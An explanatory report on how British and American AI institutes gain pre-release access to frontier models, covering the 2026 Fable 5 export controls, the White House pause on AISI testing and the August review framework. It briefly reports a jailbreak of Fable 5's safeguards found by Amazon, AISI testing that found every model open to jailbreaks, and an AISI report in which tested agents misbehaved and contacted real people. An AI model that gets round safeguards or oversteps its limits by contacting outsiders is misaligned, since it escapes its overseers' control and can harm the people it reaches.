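Developers have more reason to expect a British law than they did in 2025, when the prospect was remote. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records a question from July 2025 about whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and promised no new powers. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records that on 4 September 2026 a committee of MPs asked Narayan whether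 voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In a letter later that month to Byrne's committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which is a very mild threat. In November, MPs went further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach, though the committee can only recommend a law.

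It is less clear how much developers fear legislation. The committee points out that companies based in the United States and China build most of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover models that developers aren't yet selling there. Some developers also want legislation. White reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed five principles for AI safety laws, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The threat of a law puts less pressure on a company that is already asking for one, although the company may still dislike the law it gets.

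American developers have more to fear from the rest of their own government. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that around the beginning of May 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend its preview of Mythos, then open to 50 organisations, to another 70. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at about the same time. The companies may have preferred a cooperative tester to the stricter controls that seemed to be coming, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

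The White House's influence grew over the summer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that expects such restrictions has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. CAISI probably benefits, but it doesn't control the restrictions and can't promise that cooperation will prevent them. This pressure also didn't guarantee the government access to models. The *AI Next Steps Letter*, dated 14 May 2026, asks what policies the government would need if a company refused to share a model for financial or political reasons.

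### The pull towards softer criticism

Dependence on goodwill could also lead an institute to soften its reports, because the company it is criticising decides whether it gets access to the next model. Without lying, its staff could choose a milder adjective, leave out a borderline result, or hold a finding back until after the launch. There are honest reasons for doing each of these, so softening is difficult to detect from outside. For example, AISI's warning not to draw strong conclusions from its unfinished tests of Fable 5 is what a careful scientist would write, but a scientist worried about losing access might have written it too.

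That is a reason to think softening could happen, but there is little evidence that it has. No known public document or staff account shows either institute weakening a finding to keep its access. The Star reports that AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is clearly justified, since the work includes getting chatbots to explain how to make anthrax. The government clearly withheld findings in the case of CAISI's missing assessments, but the administration made that decision, and nothing suggests that it did so to keep developers willing to share their models.

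The closest thing to public leniency came from ministers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, when asked about the decision, replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A wish to regain access would explain such a gentle answer to a company that had just left out the government's own testers. But the statement was about access, and it doesn't show that AISI's researchers changed a test result.

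There is better evidence on the other side. AISI's August report named the models that had misbehaved, and the worst of them came from one of its closest partners. But the case was unusual because the institute had to account for its own failure and its agents had contacted real people, so it could hardly have kept quiet. AISI's report of 23 October is a stronger test because the institute had particular reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. It publicly disagreed with the company about why newer models behaved better, less than two weeks after news that it was regaining access to unreleased models.

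AISI has also been willing to alarm its own government. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Andy Burnham the day before. The Danish newspaper report *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) describes the letter as an ominous one about an advance that has sped up AI development and the risk that the people responsible will lose control. A general warning to a prime minister probably puts AISI's access at less risk than a damaging finding about one company's product, so it is weaker evidence of independence from developers.

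Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement on 1 September, exactly four weeks after AISI's report on Mythos 5. American policy explains this decision better than retaliation does, and OpenAI, whose model also appeared in the report, let AISI test a new model the same week Mythos 5.1 launched. But the timing resembles retaliation, and the suspicion alone could make AISI's staff more cautious, even if Anthropic never meant to punish anyone.

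Someone with access to AISI's files could compare its drafts with what it published. An outsider could compare its reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, where no developer can cut off its access. If AISI consistently described similar weaknesses more gently in the closed models, that would be evidence that it was softening its findings.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

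In June 2026 a minister said in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before their release. Less than three months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and AISI had not received it. In its announcement, which Jones quotes, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", but did not explain why AISI had to wait.

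OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "critical". The Next Web reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, like Britain, had no access to Mythos 5.1 and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, but in public the government cited the Astra test as a sign that cooperation was continuing.

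*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

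What the companies did after Mythos 5.1 is less clear. On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took the request to cover these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. Anthropic therefore withheld one model and reportedly a second. OpenAI shared Astra, but it is not known whether it also shared Sol and Luna.

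Formally, the White House had asked only to test first, but that can leave the second tester no time before launch. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 30 days before launch. If American officials take ten days, AISI has 20. If they take all 30, the maximum under the federal framework that officials presented in August, AISI receives the model on launch day, when the public does.

The British government seems to have made its case mostly in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that AISI would regain access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Straits Times reported that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded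 when Reuters asked about it. The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology, a firmer line than the Cabinet Office had taken in September.

Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Most other accounts describe a request. The request could have caused the restriction only if it reached Anthropic by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. That is quite possible, since the official described an existing policy, but nobody has published the request or its date.

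The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch, and AISI had also missed whatever time it would normally have had with the model before launch.

### How much the quick return counts for

The episode suggests that a third party can interrupt voluntary access simply by asking, even when developers are on good terms with AISI and willing to share their models. Anthropic had shared earlier models with the institute and said it wanted to reach more international partners. In December, White still called the work with AISI an "important collaboration". Companies have reasons to sound friendly, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted AISI to have Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI's willingness is easier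 to establish, because it had supplied Astra only weeks before Politico's report.

The White House's request was also hard to treat as an ordinary favour. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the Commerce Department had told Anthropic in June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI could offer Anthropic skilled testers and good publicity, but it could not threaten the company with anything comparable, and it had no agreement with the White House that Britain could invoke.

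However, AISI regained access within weeks, without a new law, and the Telegraph's report is not the only evidence of this. AISI's study of 23 October included Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale, so someone must have given AISI access to it. AISI also tested Anthropic's 5.2 models, apparently before their release on 9 November, since the system card mentions AISI's work. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament in a written answer, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

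The reason for the reversal is not public. Brundage had pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so American officials may have realised that they were losing useful test results. If so, AISI's expertise gave it some leverage over Washington. Or the administration may have wanted to please an ally. The Straits Times, carrying Reuters' report, interpreted the change as a softer approach to international AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had told developers on 9 October to report security incidents.

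Even a short gap can matter. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up on cyber skills, and 40 days is between a fifth and a third of that time. The return of access also came too late for AISI to examine Mythos 5.1 before its launch. No published term prevents the White House from making the same request again, so Britain depends on American officials continuing to see some benefit in sharing.

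Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was more pessimistic, arguing in September that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". The return of access suggests that AISI had not already lost it for good, but doesn't refute a prediction about the next two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British mandate would have strengthened AISI against a reluctant developer, but in September it might have left Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, to choose between British law and a White House request.

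## How findings reach government decisions

An institute that finds a fault in a model can tell the developer, which can then repair it. If the developer won't, or if the repair isn't enough, someone with more power has to learn of the finding and choose to act. In Britain, AISI's findings can reach powerful people quite easily, but those people have few ways to restrict a model. American officials have stronger powers. In June 2026 they used one to force two models off the market about a day after a warning from Amazon, not CAISI.

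### The British routes

AISI is part of a ministry, so its staff can pass findings up through DSIT to the technology secretary and to Narayan, the minister for AI. Ministers can raise a finding with the developer, stop their own departments from using the model, or propose a law. No British law gives them a specific power to hold back a model because AISI thinks it dangerous.

Findings about hacking are also clearly relevant to the NCSC, the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. If AISI learns three weeks before a launch that a model can break into a type of server that many hospitals use, the NCSC can urge the hospitals to patch those servers without naming the model. This may be the most practical use of an early finding, since it helps even if the developer changes nothing. Transformer reports that AISI works with agencies such as the NCSC and contributes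 to regulatory regimes, and that it appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. But the article doesn't name a decision that one of AISI's findings changed.

The shortest route is through Jade Leung, who is both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She can report a finding to the prime minister in one conversation, with no department in between to delay it or tone it down. But this depends on one person keeping both posts, and it probably leaves little for outsiders to examine. The two jobs can also conflict. A prime minister deciding whether to confront an American company would want an adviser who questions AISI's evidence hard, but Leung helps run the institute that produced it.

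In November AISI wrote directly to the prime minister to warn about the pace of AI development, not about a model awaiting release. No minister is publicly known to have asked a developer to delay a launch because of AISI's findings. The government's best-known intervention over frontier models was Narayan's lobbying in the autumn over whether AISI could test them at all.

### Who can act in Washington

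On paper CAISI is better placed, because the Commerce Department contains both its parent agency, NIST, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and can restrict a product. But NIST and BIS report to different under secretaries, and the first official above both is Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

Other officials who deal with AI and hacking don't have to wait for a report from CAISI. They include Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks, so it can judge a hacking tool from both an attacker's and a defender's perspective. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, largely because of the threat to the financial system.

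Some of them distrusted Anthropic before it released Fable 5, partly because of a dispute over early access. Anthropic had given Mythos to 12 American companies through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security flaws in their own software. It then added about 40 more, in consultation with security agencies. The administration later approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic told officials afterwards that it had added about 50 more.

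The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls around this time. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 went on sale.

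### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Sources cited by Fox Business said officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But Trump had signed that order only a week earlier, and officials had until August to design the review process it called for.

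On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking capabilities of every developer's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

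On Friday morning Bessent, Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Around noon officials asked to speak to Amodei. At about 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government told the company to take both models down within 90 minutes.

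Amodei joined three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials and argued that the bypass was too specific to pose much risk. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

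The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't formally ban the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. A company that checked passports might have kept its American customers. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, to cut off all users in all regions.

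### Whether Anthropic refused

Administration officials say Anthropic wouldn't take a security problem seriously. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, said that Amodei refused to act and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Fox Business reports a claim that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached.

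Anthropic's side denies the retreat. Its sources say the first call gave no details of the threat, senior staff were available throughout, and the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it.

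These accounts conflict less than they seem to. More than five hours passed between the first request for Amodei and the letter, so officials could have pleaded for hours and also set a 90-minute deadline. The officials themselves told Politico that Amodei asked for time and information. They could fairly call that a refusal because they had asked for the model to be taken down immediately, but Anthropic could fairly reply that it hadn't refused to repair the flaw. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a company should withdraw a product before examining the evidence.

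Whether the government's response was justified depends on how bad the flaw was, and the public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests, older models reproduced the one exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. The NSA might also have seen that the same technique would work on harder targets, which a test on easy vulnerabilities can't rule out.

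In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposed a better experiment. Testers would take unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and another would use the two weaker models. Neither group would know where to look. If the first group did no better, the technique had not unlocked any dangerous capabilities. CAISI or AISI could run this test, but it would take longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had.

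Officials gave other reasons too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences. Repairing a filter would not have resolved either concern, and an institute that tests models can tell officials little about either.

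It's also possible that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Months earlier the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied a connection. The best evidence that dislike wasn't the only motive is that the White House soon asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with it, to restrict a similarly capable model.

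### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had not previously used one to control access to an AI model.

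Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

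To impose a worldwide restriction, Commerce has to show that the model is controlled technology. It also has to show that letting someone use the model exports it, or "releases" it to a foreigner in the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. Finally, it has to explain why a risk from a few countries' intelligence services justifies requiring a licence for users elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant.

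The weakest claim seems to be that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

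Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of the original model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the original source code.

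*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as some hacking tools. If a model writes a working cyber-attack for a foreign user, the answer might be a controlled export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, so a tester's findings about the filters would matter legally. But the letter restricted the models, not their answers, and it didn't identify the controlled items the models would help someone develop or use.

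Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was plausible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", and the lawyers who later analysed the letter's text also had doubts. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to undo, and the legal question still seems open.

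### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day Chris Fall, who leads CAISI, held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. In an open letter, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions.

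On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and give its foreign employees access again. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter credited the company with "significant progress" but didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, would make sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the technology, because they could check a list of just over 100 American companies and agencies but not the whole public.

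The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about two and a half weeks offline. It's unclear what Anthropic had to do in return. Along with the new filter for Amazon's technique, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, lend staff to government testers and provide computing power for their work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid another shutdown. Anthropic made these voluntary promises after BIS had used a power that CAISI lacks, and they offer CAISI the sort of access it can't demand.

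### What CAISI's tests changed

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and it later tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. It is less clear whether anyone relied on the results.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of Commerce does the assessments, and named CAISI. If CAISI's evaluation led to the order, that would be the largest known effect of either institute. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

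Transformer's version fits the other evidence better. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, and the check they described to Politico was done by the NSA. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, though a CAISI report could have supplied them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier CAISI finding that they had failed. Kessler described which office does assessments but didn't cite any conclusion it had reached.

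CAISI's work may still have informed officials' thinking. It could have measured how dangerous the underlying model would be without filters, and officials could have had that in mind when they heard that the filters might fail. But nothing required them to consult CAISI. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

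CAISI's tests are more likely to have mattered when the government lifted the controls. CyberScoop quotes Lutnick as saying that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and CAISI is the part of Commerce that analyses models. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles were pressing Commerce to help restore access, so the favourable test may mainly have given officials a technical reason to do what they already wanted.

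### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration made its request to OpenAI before the model launched and without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. With Fable 5, officials had instead reacted to a reported hole in the model's safeguards.

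On Wednesday 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo reported by The Information and quoted by Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back, and released the model generally on 9 July.

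OpenAI was less affected than Anthropic, because the delay lasted only 13 days and it never had to withdraw a product. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, which probably helped. But the government made its request within two weeks of shutting down a competitor's best models. Altman agreed to the request, though he wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". Developers were also unsure whom to deal with, because the order to Anthropic had come from Commerce and the request to OpenAI from the White House.

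### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June was supposed to provide a more regular procedure. Section 3 requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to create it within 60 days.

They first had to develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking and choose the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has passed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Because the tests cover only cyber skills, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but can't work this out from public information.

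The order doesn't name CAISI. The agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, when they design the procedure, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST's director about a particular model. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that the order was written this way because some officials wanted national security agencies to handle such work. The NSA therefore has to judge how dangerous a model is while national security agencies are also seeking to use it. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

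Under the order, a developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations get a covered model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government are to "collaborate" in choosing them. Press accounts often wrongly describe the access period as 30 days before public release. If a developer wants partners to have a model on 10 September and the public to have it on 1 October, the government's 30 days would start on 11 August, 51 days before the public launch.

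Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. According to Axios, Sacks had secured this clause. But it limits only what officials may do under section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves any power that another law gives to a department. Lutnick could therefore require a licence for two models ten days after the president signed the order without contradicting its text.

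The order also doesn't say what officials should do if the review finds a serious problem. If they found one on the 29th day, they could ask the developer to wait or use export controls, as they had in June. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

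### The August framework

Officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would discuss the tests with companies, but that the White House official gave no details of the metrics or how results would be reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reportedly attended the White House meeting the next day. The administration has kept the text private, so the following account comes from people who saw it or heard about it.

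The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined which abilities or risks would qualify. That leaves the government a good deal of freedom to decide which models to see.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the government wanted to help American developers of open models compete with China. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. It might do little harm while open models are months behind closed ones, since the government would already have examined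 a closed model with similar capabilities. It would do much more harm if an open model became dangerously capable first.

During the review, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes "employee" to mean the developer's own staff. If that's right, the framework covers the period when a company is already using a model it hasn't released, which most testing agreements don't cover. The restriction would also be expensive for a company that relies on its newest model to write code, which could make it slower to submit models for review.

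### The September pact and the months since

In September, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, who could produce new findings. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and it is unclear from the reported pledges whether the auditors will tell the government about a serious problem. The companies have until 31 December to hire them, so there is no track record to judge yet.

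There is some evidence of how the August framework works in practice, but it is hard to interpret. In the first three days of September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public despite rating its cyber capability as "critical". Officials may have reviewed both models and treated them differently because of their safeguards, or each company may have chosen its own kind of launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders couldn't check either explanation against its terms.

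By the end of that month, American testing before release had apparently become routine, since the official who defended the request to keep models from AISI said such testing was the policy for every new frontier model. If some CAISI officials move to the White House as planned, CAISI's findings could reach decision-makers much faster than they did in June, but its staff would also work closer to the people who overruled or ignored other agencies that month.

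No second export-control order against a frontier model is publicly known. That could mean the new arrangements solve problems before launch, or that developers now avoid anything that might prompt another order.

### Who approves early access

In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval of which partners get their most capable cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Constantin relays both claims. CNBC's source also said the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The June order called for such a clearinghouse to find security holes and coordinate repairs but gave it no role in choosing a developer's customers.

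The official's statement is wrong about June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick decided who could have Mythos 5, and days later he used the word "approve" about Fable 5. Since the controls ended, the statement has been legally correct, because a developer doesn't need a licence to release a model. It may also fairly describe most public launches, for which there is little evidence of formal approval.

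For early access, by contrast, Altman's memo described the government approving individual customers. OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it was coordinating with officials to expand access to Mythos 5, and used similar words about Mythos 5.1 in September. Companies might describe ordinary consultation in this way, but taken with CNBC's two sources, the statements suggest that by the summer the government could at least block a partner it didn't want. Companies outside the process found it hard to follow. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as highly sought after and its workings as unclear.

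No developer is known to have given an organisation early access after the government objected, which would be the clearest test. The nearest case is Anthropic's decision in the spring to add about 50 organisations to a list that officials had already approved. That episode ended with one company losing access and the NSA pushing for export controls. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now know that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if they don't follow the process in the June order. A developer could challenge such a restriction in court and might well win, but it would probably have to keep its model offline until the court ruled.

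## What is published and how independent the institutes are

Outsiders learned of most of these decisions from leaks and company announcements, and they learn about the institutes' tests in much the same way. A few tests lead to a full public report, others get a paragraph in a developer's system card, and many are never mentioned publicly.

### Who controls the wording

Outsiders learn the most from an institute's own report on a named model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that the model succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company, the model completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anyone can compare those numbers with Anthropic's own or with the scores of later models. Other kinds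 of record are less informative, or are written by someone other than the institute.

| Kind of record | From AISI | From CAISI | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a named model | Claude Mythos Preview; Kimi K3 (joint) | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 (joint) | The institute and the officials above it |
| Passage in a developer's document | Jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Praise for Fable 5's safeguards | The developer |
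| Trend report | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | None known, but its reports on Chinese models include trend charts | The institute and the officials above it |
| Running total | Every model tested was open to jailbreaks | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | The institute or its parent body |

A developer that paraphrases a finding can choose the mildest accurate wording. AISI can limit this by publishing its own account, as it did in October for Mythos 5. CAISI has been less able to do so since June. When Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", readers had no CAISI report to check for any conditions the researchers had attached.

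Most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations evidently produced no public report. By May 2026 it had published about five known reports on particular models, two of them jointly with AISI in 2024. One report can draw on several evaluations, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

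The security reason is known only in general terms. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The instruction may also have had a bureaucratic reason, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

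Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI, through its reports, had warned American businesses about security holes in DeepSeek's models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also pointed out that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore not learn how the government had scored its model.

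### What CAISI published anyway

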